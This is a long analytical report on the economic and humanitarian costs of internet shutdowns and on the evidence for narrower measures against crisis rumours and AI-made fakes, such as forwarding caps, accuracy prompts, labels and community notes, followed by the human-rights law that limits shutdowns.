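The formula also compares the shutdown with a normal day, but it should compare it with a crisis day with the network on. If a riot and a curfew would have stopped half of the region's online business anyway, the shutdown accounts for only the other half, or $4.1 million.

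The best-known version of the formula is in West (2016), *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, written for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. The $2.4 billion total covers 81 shutdowns in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016. It includes a multiplier from a 2009 study, which estimated that each internet job supports about 1.54 others elsewhere in the economy. West therefore multiplies the direct loss by about 2.54, which would raise the $8.2 million in the example to $20.9 million. That seems too high for a short shutdown, because those other jobs don't disappear when the network is off for three days.

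West's figures for platform blocks are weaker still, and nationwide platform blocks make up 43% of the total. A study of the United States in 2013 found that free services such as Google, Facebook and Wikipedia added 0.23% to GDP, and West applied that percentage to other countries. West put Morocco's loss at $320 million over 182 days, although the country had blocked only voice calls on apps such as Skype and WhatsApp. West nevertheless calls the total conservative, because it leaves out lost taxes, worker productivity and investor confidence.

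### Global totals for 2025

NetBlocks, which monitors internet outages, built an online calculator that adapts the Brookings formula. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* used it to estimate the global cost for that year at $19.7 billion, up from $7.69 billion in 2024. Russia accounted for $11.9 billion, followed by Venezuela ($1.91 billion) and Myanmar ($1.89 billion). However, Njoya (2026), in *Africa Suffers $1.11 Billion Loss From Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, reports that Top10VPN's figure for sub-Saharan Africa fell from $1.56 billion.

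About $3.7 billion of Russia's total comes from one kind of throttling, which let only roughly the first 16 kilobytes of many Western-hosted websites load. Top10VPN treated the throttling as a platform outage and calls the resulting figure a "high-level approximation".

Top10VPN's counting rules can also change its total by billions of dollars. It stops counting a platform block after a year because it assumes people have switched to other services. Its global total fell from $24.61 billion in 2022 to $9.13 billion in 2023, partly because Russia's wartime social media bans passed that limit, even though the platforms were still blocked.

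Top10VPN reviews VPNs and, in its report on the cost of shutdowns, advises readers to install one. It also says that it opposes shutdowns. A high total supports both its business and its position, though this doesn't make the figure wrong.

In September 2026 the telecom company Vodafone published *Network Shutdowns in a Connected World*, which puts the cost of shutdowns in 2025 at nearly $20 billion. This estimate is probably not independent of Top10VPN's, because Vodafone's press release also matches Top10VPN's figures for the number of people affected (about 800 million) and the growth in hours of blackouts (47%) and social media blocks (66%).

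Vodafone's operating licenses require it to obey lawful shutdown orders, according to its report *Network shutdowns*, and critics blame it when it does. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Mozambique* describes criticism of Vodafone's subsidiary Vodacom for cooperating with shutdowns during protests in Mozambique. *Network shutdowns* proposes that governments put orders in writing and submit them to independent oversight. The proposal may be a good one, but it also serves Vodafone's interests because it would help protect the company from such criticism.

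### A statistical estimate

The Internet Society's NetLoss calculator uses past economic data instead of assuming what share of the economy is digital. *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) describes its original two-step method. The first step predicts shutdowns from elections, earlier shutdowns, unrest and the government's technical ability to cut access. The second tests whether GDP is lower where the model predicts more shutdowns, after adjusting for inflation, education and other differences.

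Using predicted shutdowns is meant to account for the possibility that economic trouble causes shutdowns as well as resulting from them. This works only if the factors used to predict shutdowns, such as elections and the ability to cut access, affect GDP solely through shutdowns. The current calculator also uses earlier shutdowns as a predictor. These probably don't meet that condition, because a country that repeatedly cuts access is often in a long conflict that would damage its economy even without shutdowns.

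Tagat and colleagues say their estimates are correlations and don't establish cause. They also tried two other statistical methods, and both gave estimates too imprecise to rule out no effect on GDP. The dollar figures vary even more:

| Source | One day offline in India |
|---|---|
| NetBlocks calculator, as cited by Tagat and colleagues | $1.43 billion |
| Tagat and colleagues, main text | $68 million |
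| Tagat and colleagues, appendix | $8 billion |
| Internet Society, 2025 formula | $8.3 million |

The two figures from Tagat and colleagues differ by a factor of more than 100. The main text gives the loss from each extra day as 0.003 percentage points of GDP, but the appendix multiplies GDP by 0.003, which is 0.3%. That may explain most of the gap. The paper also reports an average cost of $86.58 per person for each extra day, which can't be right for a typical country that cuts access, because such countries have an average GDP of about $7,500 per person in the paper's data, or $21 a day.

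The last figure in the table comes from Internet Society (2025), whose worked example puts ten days without internet in India at $83 million. The formula multiplies the loss by the share of the year's shutdowns that were of the same type, 35% in this case. If officials had ordered fewer platform blocks that year, the share would have been higher, and so would the estimated cost of the same ten days. Another Internet Society example puts a day offline in Italy at close to $5 million, or less than 10 cents per resident, which is surely too low. The Internet Society's estimates are low even though it opposes shutdowns and so has an interest in high ones.

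The consulting firm Deloitte's estimate falls between these extremes. Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* gives Deloitte's figures as 1% of daily GDP lost in a country with medium connectivity and 0.4% in one with low connectivity. At 1%, the region in the earlier example would lose about $820,000 in three days, a tenth of the simple accounting figure. Deloitte wrote its report, *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity*, for Facebook, which had an obvious interest in discouraging blocks.

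### Iran's daily losses

Estimates for Iran's 2026 blackouts look more consistent. NetBlocks put the cost at more than $37 million a day, according to the University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever*. In April, an official at Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses at $30–40 million a day, or $70–80 million with indirect damage. *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (Factnameh, 2026) quotes the official and gives its own estimate of $40 million in direct losses.

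These sources may not be independent, since the NetBlocks figure was already in the news in January. Their totals also disagree. Factnameh put direct damage at more than $2.5 billion 47 days into the wartime blackout, but 47 days at $40 million a day is only $1.9 billion. Adding the January blackout, which lasted 20 days according to SBS (2026), would bring the total to $2.7 billion, so Factnameh may have included it.

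A week later, an official at Iran's computer guild put the loss since February 28 at around $1 billion, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran’s internet curbs cost digital economy $1bn since late February* (2026). The same official put the daily loss at $30–35 million, which adds up to at least $1.6 billion over those 53 days.

At $30–40 million a day, direct costs over the whole wartime blackout come to roughly $2.6–3.5 billion. But the country was being bombed for part of that time, and many businesses would have lost customers even with the internet on.

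### Evidence from firms and workers

Surveying businesses avoids some of these assumptions. Tagat and colleagues cite a World Bank report in which over a third of companies surveyed in Myanmar said limited internet access had severely constrained their operations. The World Bank put the cost of Myanmar's shutdowns between February and December 2021 at nearly $2.8 billion. The coup took place that February, so companies also faced strikes, violence and a collapsing economy.

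The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce and Industry estimated that six months of the region's shutdown caused more than $2.4 billion in losses and eliminated nearly 500,000 jobs. But authorities had also restricted people's movement, which would have reduced shops' sales even with the internet on. The chamber may have had a reason to estimate high, because it represents businesses that wanted service restored.

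Research on jobs gives some reason to expect real losses from shutdowns. Chiplunkar and Goldberg, cited by Tagat and colleagues, found that the arrival of 3G mobile internet increased employment in developing countries. However, a lasting gain in access is very different from losing it for three days. Accidental outages like those in Germany would be a better comparison, and Tagat and colleagues plan to study outages caused by cable cuts and extreme weather.

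### Wages, food and emergencies

The people who lose most in a shutdown may add little to its estimated cost. Human Rights Watch's *No Internet Means No Work, No Pay, No Food*, published in 2023 with the Internet Freedom Foundation, draws on more than 70 interviews about shutdowns in India. A government program there guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year, but supervisors have to record attendance through an app. One supervisor said that during a 2022 shutdown in Haryana, an official told workers to stop because the government couldn't pay them unless their attendance was recorded online.

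The program pays between 204 and 333 rupees a day ($2.47 to $4.02). If 100,000 workers lost three days each, they would lose between $740,000 and $1.2 million in total wages, which is small in a $10 billion economy but serious for each household. Some workers might make up the days later.

Food can be harder to postpone. Shops that hand out subsidized grain must check customers' fingerprints against a national identity database, using a machine with a mobile SIM card. A shopkeeper told Human Rights Watch that the machine doesn't work without the internet, so he can't hand out the grain. Village service centers, where people withdraw cash and apply for documents, also stop working during a shutdown, and their operators lose their commissions.

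Interviews can't show how many people went hungry, but they do reveal harms that planners could prevent. Officials could let shops distribute grain using a paper list and let supervisors record workers' attendance by hand. Without such backups, cutting mobile data can stop wages and food from reaching the poorest people even when banks and government offices stay online.

A shutdown can also coincide with an emergency unrelated to rumors. On September 29, 2025, Afghanistan's Taliban government cut internet and phone service across the country for about two days, four weeks after an earthquake in the east killed more than 2,000 people. The blackout disrupted emergency communication in the earthquake area, as well as flights and banking. Afghanistan produces roughly $17 billion a year. Even with West's average digital share for developing countries (4.9%), the basic formula, which gives no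 extra weight to emergency calls, would put the loss at only about $5 million.

Harm to health care is also easy to miss. In March 2015, Pakistan cut mobile service within five kilometers of a military parade near Islamabad, and West reports that this affected a major hospital and an airport. Human Rights Watch found that the shutdown and movement restrictions in Kashmir severely affected medical and emergency services. These accounts show disruption, but not how many patients it harmed. Hospitals could measure part of the harm by comparing how long heart attack and stroke patients on either side of a shutdown boundary took to reach treatment.

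### When a shutdown would be worth its cost

Officials first need to know how much a shutdown would reduce the chance of violence. If the three-day blackout in the example lowered the risk of a riot from 40% to 20%, it would prevent one riot for every five uses, at about $41 million each. If it lowered the risk from 2% to 1%, each riot prevented would cost $822 million. Officials would have to add lost wages, missed medical care and any killings the blackout enabled to these figures.

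With synthetic media, many decisions could fall into the second case, because most fakes won't start a riot. A government that reliably cut access in response would also let its enemies inflict millions of dollars in losses with a video that cost a few dollars.

It is uncertain whether shutdowns reduce unrest or worsen it. If Schiller is right that riots subside more slowly without the internet, a shutdown that begins after a riot has started is not justified even if it does very little economic or humanitarian harm. An Indian parliamentary committee found in 2021 that there was no proof shutdowns had worked in public emergencies. In 2023 it urged the government to study both their economic impact and their effectiveness.

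A planner would also have to show that a blackout prevents enough more harm than a smaller measure to justify its extra cost. To prevent cheating in exams in 2025, Jordan restricted only messaging apps, for at most 90 minutes at a time, from a few cell towers near exam centers. The restrictions were too small for Top10VPN to include in its total. Officials could rarely be as precise during a riot, because exams have known times and places and riots usually don't. They could still compare shutting down one district with shutting down a whole state, or a six-hour shutdown with a three-day one.

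Vodafone's framework would allow a shutdown only with evidence of a specific and credible threat, proof that no less restrictive option is available, and expected benefits that outweigh the harms. These conditions resemble the legal tests of necessity and proportionality. Governments would also report publicly on how well each shutdown had worked. Such reports would be more useful if officials recorded their estimate of the risk before ordering the shutdown, because if no riot occurs, they can claim afterward that the shutdown prevented one.

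## Tests of narrower measures: sharing limits, labels, notes and official alerts

Officials can't show that a shutdown is the least restrictive option unless they know what narrower measures would achieve. Researchers have tested several of these measures in large randomized trials, though mostly in calmer conditions than a riot.

Speed matters because a false video can gain most of its audience within hours. Only measures that don't require anyone to establish the facts can take effect in the first hour. A cap on forwarding messages can start at once because it applies to true and false messages alike, but a fact-checker first has to find out what happened.

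### Caps on forwarding

WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, but it can limit how many chats a person forwards a message to at once. It lowered that limit from 20 to five. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) notes that misinformation had contributed to violence in India, including lynchings. In Sri Lanka, Facebook capped Messenger forwards at five chats at a time, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook begins limiting Facebook Messenger message forwarding in Myanmar* (2019).

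De Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues estimated the effect of such caps in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019). They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and tracked 784,000 different images around elections. They then linked groups that shared a member and simulated a message spreading through the network with forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256. Lower limits slowed the message about tenfold, or up to a hundredfold in another estimate comparing limits of 5 and 256, but a highly viral message still reached everyone.

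With the limit at five, the simulated message reached 60% of users in the Indian groups within 200 minutes. It took about two days to reach half the users in Brazil and more than two weeks to reach 80% in Indonesia. The simulation probably overstates the speed in India, because it drew each person's delay before forwarding from the gaps between successive posts of the same image. When many people are sharing an image, those gaps are much shorter than the time any one of them waits. The simulation also slows the spread by limiting each user to five groups in total, whereas a real user can forward a message to five chats and then to another five.

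Field evidence is harder to get, and de Freitas Melo and colleagues knew of none in 2019. WhatsApp can count forwards, but encryption prevents it from identifying the false ones. Even a large drop in forwards wouldn't show that rumors had declined more than corrections.

A sharing cap also slows corrections. Meta's *How We Adapt Our Systems In Response To Heightened Risk* (2022) concedes that lowering the Messenger limit can make it harder to share useful information. If people stop spreading a rumor mainly because someone sends them a correction, a cap may delay the rumor without reducing the number who eventually hear it. A delay is still useful if police need a few hours to name a suspect. A cap is less effective against automated accounts, since an operator with 1,000 accounts, each limited to five chats, can still reach 5,000 chats at once.

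### Prompts before sharing

A prompt asks people to think about accuracy before they share. It doesn't require anyone to know which posts are false, so a platform could show prompts as soon as a crisis begins, even in an encrypted app.

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports the largest test. Researchers at Meta randomly assigned 33 million Facebook users to see either ordinary ads or ordinary ads with about three replaced by reminders about accuracy over three weeks. In the hour after the first reminder, people who had shared misinformation the week before were 2.6% less likely to share any. About 220 of every 10,000 such people would have shared misinformation in that hour without the reminder, and about six fewer did with it. Over the full three weeks, the effect was too small to detect.

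A second trial, on Twitter, randomly assigned 75,763 users to see either about three reminders a day for at least eight days or none. The reminders made active users who had recently shared low-quality content 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share such content. Repetition may explain why the effect was larger than in the first trial, but the two trials also measured misinformation differently.

People easily scroll past an ad, so a prompt that appears when someone tries to share a post might work better. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested such prompts on people who had just chosen to share disinformation. Between 66% and 78% of them shared it anyway, depending on the prompt. The 22% to 34% who didn't may overstate the prompts' advantage over the ads, because everyone counted had first chosen to share. The sharing rate could therefore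 only fall, and some people might have changed their minds just because they were asked again.

Evidence from outside rich countries also points to small effects. *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Africa* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2023) tested 40 combinations of measures on Facebook Messenger users in Kenya and Nigeria. The published version, *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria*, reports that accuracy prompts reduced the sharing of false posts by 4.9%. Warning flags and links to related articles had no effect. The posts were about COVID-19, and the trial measured what people said they would share.

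Small effects can matter when a rumor is barely growing. In the earlier example where a fifth of online spread survived a shutdown, R was 1.08 and 14% of people eventually heard the rumor. If prompts reduced spread by 2.6%, R would fall to 1.05 and fewer than 10% would hear it. If R were 3, the same prompts would barely change how many people heard it.

Accuracy prompts are likely to work least well against convincing synthetic media. Lin and Pennycook point out that these prompts reduce sharing only of content that people already consider inaccurate. A prompt would not stop someone who believes an AI-made massacre video from sharing it.

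More demanding designs can have larger effects. Nextdoor, an app for neighbors, replaced a blank text box for reporting suspicious people with questions about what they were doing, and rejected descriptions that gave only race. Garland and colleagues report that racial profiling fell by 75%, but people abandoned 50% more reports. These are the company's own unpublished figures, and some of the abandoned reports may have been useful warnings. Garland and colleagues add that little is known about how such measures work at different scales.

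### Emergency settings on platforms

Platforms can also change what their feeds show. Meta's list of temporary crisis measures includes showing widely shared posts to fewer people, hiding friends lists, and demoting posts that probably break its rules without waiting for a review. Meta could apply all of these within the first hour if it were already watching the country. The list dates from December 2022 and has no figures on how well the measures work.

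The best evidence comes from the 2020 US election. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, followed about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. Facebook's emergency "break the glass" measures were in force from about October 9 to December 10 and again from January 1. The dates are approximate because Meta didn't give the academic researchers the details they asked for, although some of its staff were coauthors.

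Before October 9, false posts with at least 100 reshares averaged 770. The average fell to 495 during the first emergency period, rose to 572 when Facebook relaxed the settings, and fell to 534 when it restored them. Daily views of these posts dropped from about 50 million in July to almost none just before the election, then rose again after the settings ended in December.

This pattern is consistent with the settings having worked, but much of the decline in views came before October 9, so something else must have contributed. Views also jumped the day after the election, while the settings were in force. Settings that work for weeks may therefore fail when a sudden event occurs. González-Bailón and colleagues say the pattern cannot be interpreted definitively, partly because Facebook may have made other changes that it never disclosed.

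They also found that about 1% of users accounted for most reshares of misinformation. A platform could in principle slow only those accounts. But Facebook's regular penalties mainly targeted pages and groups, even though individual users started 89% of the posts that fact-checkers rated false. The users who reshare the most misinformation may also be different in a crisis, if people who have never shared a rumor start to do so after an attack.

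Removing all reshared posts also removes real news. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports a randomized trial in which some Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months around the same election. They saw less content from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw less political news overall and knew less about the news afterward. Their political attitudes didn't change. As in the deactivation experiments, everyone else's feed stayed the same, so the trial can't show how a rumor would spread if nobody saw reshares.

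Facebook has also used special measures where it feared ethnic violence. Facebook's *Understanding Social Media and Conflict* (2019) describes visits to countries including Myanmar and Sri Lanka, and efforts to reduce the spread of borderline posts that could inflame tensions. Meta's *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (2021) says the company had placed Ethiopia in its highest risk category two years earlier, although less than 10% of the population used Facebook. Changing Facebook's settings can't directly slow a rumor among the rest. A platform also can't demote incitement that neither its software nor its staff can read, and Facebook had too few Sinhala-speaking moderators in Sri Lanka.

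### Labels and provenance records

A label tells viewers that AI made or altered a picture. To decide what to label, platforms mostly rely on users to disclose AI use or on information stored in the file. Software can also help detect AI-made images, but it is often unreliable on output from new models. Someone who wants to start a riot won't disclose that a picture is fake, so the most dangerous fakes may be the least likely to be labeled.

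Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested labels for AI-made images by having 1,354 people judge news posts with pictures. The posts paired both true and false claims with AI-made and human-made images. As intended, fewer people believed false claims with AI-made images when those images were labeled. But participants also became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more hesitant about true claims with labeled AI-made images.

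The increased belief in false claims with human-made images is a serious problem in a crisis. The photo of the supposed nurse in Manipur showed a real murder victim, and many of the false posts after Sri Lanka's Easter bombings used old but genuine pictures. A perfect system for labeling AI content would have left all of these pictures unlabeled, and might have made the false claims about them more believable.

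Earlier research found that putting warnings on some false posts makes false posts without warnings seem more accurate, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Explaining the labeling policy doesn't remove the effect, according to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). If an operator released 50 versions of a fake video and a platform labeled 30, the other 20 might seem more credible.

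Labels also do less to change behavior than belief. In a representative British sample, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had few broader effects. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested AI-written policy arguments on 1,601 Americans and found them about as persuasive with a label as without one. That makes sense, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. A label should matter more on a video of an event, because knowing that AI made the video removes most of the reason to believe the event happened.

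*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes research suggesting that a warning that a post may be misleading discourages sharing more than a label that only mentions AI. Such warnings usually take longer to appear, because someone has to judge that the post is misleading, while a label about AI can appear automatically.

Mistakes are also likely. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) warns that errors may be more common in some languages than in others and that people may falsely report genuine content as a deepfake. A commander, for example, could have supporters report a real video of his troops as fake. Honest creators may also avoid disclosing their use of AI for fear of losing engagement. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which labeled posts attracted less of it.

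Provenance records help people prove that a file is real. Under the main standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches signed data about who made the file, what tool they used and how it was edited. Changing the data breaks the signature. A journalist abroad could check an intact record in seconds, without waiting for other footage of the same event.

However, Höltervennhoff and colleagues explain that screenshots and platforms that don't support the standard remove the record, so viewers can learn almost nothing from a missing one. Witnesses may also remove it on purpose. In Iran, some people deleted their videos for fear of arrest, and they would be unlikely to want a file that named them. For now, provenance is more useful to newsrooms than to a frightened person who has been forwarded a video.

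### Fact-checks and crowd-written notes

Volunteers on X can write short corrections to posts through Community Notes. A note is shown publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) provide the best test in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, and 6,757 of them received a public note. For each post with a note, they built a comparison from similar posts without one that had grown at the same pace until the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, the posts with notes gained 46% fewer reposts and 14% fewer views than their comparisons.

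Counted from when each post went up, the reduction in reposts was only 12%. The two figures imply that about three-quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note appeared. Speed made a large difference:

| Time from post to public note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 12–23 hours | 44% | 12% |
| 23–47 hours | 39% | 4% |
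| More than 47 hours | 6% | 0.1% |

The study left out posts that received a note in less than an hour, so it can't show what a note would do in the first hour. Posts that get quick notes may also differ from the rest. Slaughter and colleagues found larger reductions when the note's writer was concerned about altered media, which is encouraging for countering AI fakes.

If a note appeared instantly and reduced all sharing of a rumor by 46%, R in the earlier illustration would fall from 3 to about 1.6. The number of spreaders would double every 1.6 hours instead of every 30 minutes, and about 65% of people would eventually hear the rumor instead of 94%. That would be a large benefit without disconnecting anyone, but it wouldn't stop the rumor.

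In practice, notes have been slow. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites research in which only 13.5% of helpful notes had appeared by the time a post reached its half-life. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that on health posts, a median of 10.4 hours passed before someone wrote a note, and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Most notes never get a verdict, and *Better with Experience* (2026) reports that raters eventually found only 10.1% of health notes helpful.

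Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems propose notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that one AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. When this AI and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, the AI was first 60% of the time. The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in about a year.

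Even so, few notes are likely to appear in the first hour. The AI finds posts through feeds based on users' requests for notes and on other signals, such as users asking Grok whether a post is true. In the largest feed, a tenth of posts arrive within nine minutes of being posted, but the median post is three hours old when it arrives. A note then needs about ten ratings from people before X can show it. Miller and colleagues don't report how long the whole process takes.

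The AI also doesn't write a note if it can't find good enough sources, which will often happen when a video has just appeared and nobody has checked it. Miller and colleagues say human writers often do better on fast-changing topics. AI may therefore help most with recycled footage, because it can find the original online within minutes.

*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that the first reply disputing a misleading post typically appeared after six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for the first note. But readers can't easily tell a correct reply from a confident guess, and people can call a real video fake. A platform could respond to a burst of such replies by slowing the post's spread until someone has checked it.

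*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites evidence that notes provoke angrier replies and can draw attention to a post. Slaughter and colleagues found that posts gained views faster after notes that came more than 47 hours late. The type of rumor may matter too. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* describes a study in which notes worked well against rumors that people hoped were true, while links to related news worked better against rumors that people feared. Most rumors in a riot are ones that people fear, but the trial in Kenya and Nigeria found no benefit from related articles, so it isn't clear that such links would help.

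Professional fact-checkers are short of time too, and neither they nor volunteers can attach a correction to an encrypted message. They have to wait for someone to send them the rumor.

### Alerts, radio and official rumor pages

Authorities can send phone alerts without a platform's help. In a cell broadcast, selected towers transmit a short message to every compatible phone in range, without the sender needing any phone numbers. The message doesn't use the internet, so it can still arrive when mobile data is off, unless the blackout also shuts down the towers.

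Officials can send an alert in moments, but they first have to know what to say. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones a false warning of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. An alert that denies a rumor could also introduce it to people who hadn't heard it. Practical guidance, such as which roads are safe, avoids some of this risk. It may also be more believable, since Shibutani thought denials usually fail.

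Radio reaches people without smartphones, often in local languages, and a battery-powered set works during a power cut. A presenter can explain more than an alert can, and can interview a doctor or religious leader whom listeners trust. But listeners can't easily check what they hear, and a station can itself spread hatred, as one did during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda.

An official rumor page lists false claims alongside what officials know. It costs little and lets reporters check several claims at once, but people have to be online and think to look at it. A denial can also fail to reach the people who most need it. Uganda's regulator, for example, posted one on X while providers there seemed to be blocking X.

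All these channels depend on trust. Where people suspect the police of killing protesters, few will believe a police alert that nobody has died, even if it is true. A hospital, a religious council or a local radio station might be more convincing, provided it can check the facts itself.

### Tip lines and Una Hakika

A tip line lets people send in a rumor and ask whether it is true. The services in Taiwan and India described earlier can return an existing fact-check quickly or pass a new question to a person. They also let checkers see messages from encrypted chats that users choose to forward.

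Una Hakika, Swahili for "Are you sure?", does this without needing the internet. The nonprofit Sentinel Project set it up in Kenya's Tana Delta in January 2014, after massacres between the Orma and Pokomo communities in 2012 and 2013. The Sentinel Project's *Una Hakika?* (2015) describes rumors as a major contributor to the conflict and says people seemed to have spread some of them deliberately. According to DW, one rumor was that a Pokomo man had posed as a health worker and injected Orma children with poison. That rumor resembles the sterilization rumors in Sri Lanka.

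According to Open University's *Sentinel Project 'Una Hakika' (Are you sure?)*, someone who hears a rumor can send the service a free text message at a short number. Staff try to verify the rumor and then tell the community whether it is true. The service also uses phone calls and volunteers called community ambassadors, who can report rumors and pass on answers in person. In a survey cited by DW, 81% of people in the area owned a mobile phone, but fewer than half of those phones could use the internet.

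The project later expanded to all of Tana River County, to Lamu County and to the main slums of Nairobi. Communication Initiative's *Una Hakika Project* puts the total population of these areas at more than one million, though this isn't the number of users.

The Sentinel Project's 2015 review of successes and failures lists high uptake, trust and effective information gathering during emergencies, but also continued violence. The service may still have prevented some violence. Testing this would require a comparison with similar villages that didn't have the service. Researchers could introduce it in randomly chosen areas first, which would be far easier to justify than randomly cutting off internet access to whole towns.

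The network's speed depends on having someone nearby who can check a story. If the story is about a poisoned child, an ambassador might visit the clinic within the hour. An AI-made picture with no original to trace needs this kind of local check. But a volunteer can't safely investigate a reported massacre while armed men are still in the area. The network also has to exist before the crisis, because people won't trust a phone number they first see during a riot.

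### When platforms or governments won't cooperate

Most of the online measures need a company to act. In Sri Lanka, Facebook took notice only after the 2018 block. The threat of a block may therefore make platforms respond faster, though a small country whose users bring in little advertising has less influence.

Platforms may also be too willing to cooperate with governments. A government that can order the removal of individual posts could have targeted the real video of the assault in Manipur by arguing that the video might provoke revenge. Fewer people may notice a missing post than a blackout, which makes removal less harmful to the public as a whole but easier to abuse. A forwarding cap or a general prompt is harder to misuse this way because it doesn't single out anyone's posts.

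### Comparison with shutdowns

The table compares these measures with the two broadest forms of shutdown. The entries on alerts, radio and rumor pages are based on how those channels work, not on trials with rumors.

| Measure | Acts in the first hour? | Evidence | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding cap | Yes | Simulations: slower spread, but no stop | Everyone on the app, including encrypted chats | Slows warnings and corrections |
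| Accuracy prompt | Yes | Field trials: 2.6% to 6.3% less likely to share | Users of platforms that adopt it | Few known, but weak against convincing fakes |
| Emergency feed settings | Yes, if the platform is ready | Facebook data before, during and after use in 2020 | One platform's feeds | Hide some accurate posts |
| AI label | Only if someone or something identifies the file | Experiment with 1,354 people | Labeled posts | Makes false claims with real pictures more believable |
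| Provenance record | Yes, if intact | Technical; little about public belief | Files from supporting cameras and software | Can identify a witness |
| Fact-check or crowd-written note | Rarely | 46% fewer reposts after a note, 12% overall | Public posts | Angrier replies; late notes can revive a post |
| Phone alert | Yes, once officials know what to say | Inference from how it works | Compatible phones near chosen towers | Can repeat a rumor or cause a false alarm |
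| Radio | Yes, once a station has facts | Inference from how it works | Anyone with a receiver | Hard for listeners to check |
| Official rumor page | Only once officials have facts | Inference from how it works | People online who look for it | Can repeat rumors |
| Tip line or Una Hakika | Sometimes | Project reports without a comparison area | People who ask, and their neighbors | Can put local checkers at risk |
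| Platform block | Yes, if ordered in time | Facebook activity and a survey in Sri Lanka | Users who don't get around it | Cuts off witnesses and fact-checkers |
| Blackout | Yes, if ordered in time | Fewer attacks in German outages; riots faded more slowly in India | Nearly everyone in the area | Lost income and medical help; can hide killings |

A government can combine most of the narrower measures. A forwarding cap could slow a false video while an Una Hakika ambassador visits the supposed scene, and an alert or radio program could then report what the ambassador found. A blackout prevents most of these combinations because it leaves only radio, word of mouth and any phone service the order doesn't cut.

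## Legal limits and emergency plans

A government that can slow a rumor without disconnecting anyone has to justify cutting people off. Most countries accepted this duty when they joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information. Article 19 of the treaty allows limits on that freedom only if they are set out in law, serve a legitimate aim, and are necessary and proportionate.

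### The human-rights test

Legality means that a law must authorize the measure and be clear enough for people to foresee when officials might use it. A shutdown fails this part of the test if a minister simply phones an operator and asks it to cut off a city's internet. The aim must be one the treaty lists, such as public order, national security or the rights of other people. Preventing a riot qualifies, but shielding a government from criticism doesn't.

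A measure is necessary only if it helps to achieve the aim and no milder measure would do. It is proportionate only if the expected benefit justifies the harm. The harm from a shutdown depends on the area, the length and the services affected. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites to stop one website. During a declared emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a government may suspend some of its treaty duties, but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

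Evidence on whether shutdowns work therefore matters legally. If Schiller's results for India are right, a shutdown in the middle of a riot isn't necessary, because it doesn't help. A government could cite the German outages to defend a shutdown that began before a crowd formed, but it would have to show that violence was likely, not just possible.

In a 2022 report, the UN human rights office concluded that no government can justify a blanket shutdown. For narrower shutdowns, it called for a clear public law, advance approval from a court or another independent body, and notice to the public. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in 2020 that governments must not block or hinder internet connections in relation to peaceful assemblies. Neither document binds national courts, and some courts have given governments more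 freedom to shut down the internet.

### India's ruling on Kashmir

Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the Kashmir Times, challenged the shutdown that began in Kashmir in August 2019. On January 10, 2020, India's Supreme Court ruled that the constitution protects speech and trade carried out over the internet. The court barred indefinite shutdowns and required officials to publish shutdown orders so that people can challenge them. It also required a committee to review each shutdown every seven working days.

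But instead of restoring service, the court told the authorities to review their own orders. High-speed mobile internet returned only in February 2021, more than a year later. When another group asked for faster service in May 2020, the court handed the decision to a committee of senior officials from the governments responsible for the restrictions.

Compliance has been poor. Human Rights Watch found that 11 of the 18 Indian states that shut down the internet between 2020 and 2022 didn't publish their orders as the ruling required. The ruling has still been useful where officials follow it, because lawyers can challenge a published order.

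### Togo and New Caledonia

Togo cut internet access in September 2017 during protests against its president. Amnesty International Togo, several other groups and a journalist sued in the court of ECOWAS, a bloc of West African states. Togo argued that it had acted to protect national security, but the court ruled against it in June 2020 because no national law authorized the cuts. The court awarded each claimant 2 million CFA francs (about $3,400) and told the government to prevent a repeat, but Togo throttled the internet in 2025.

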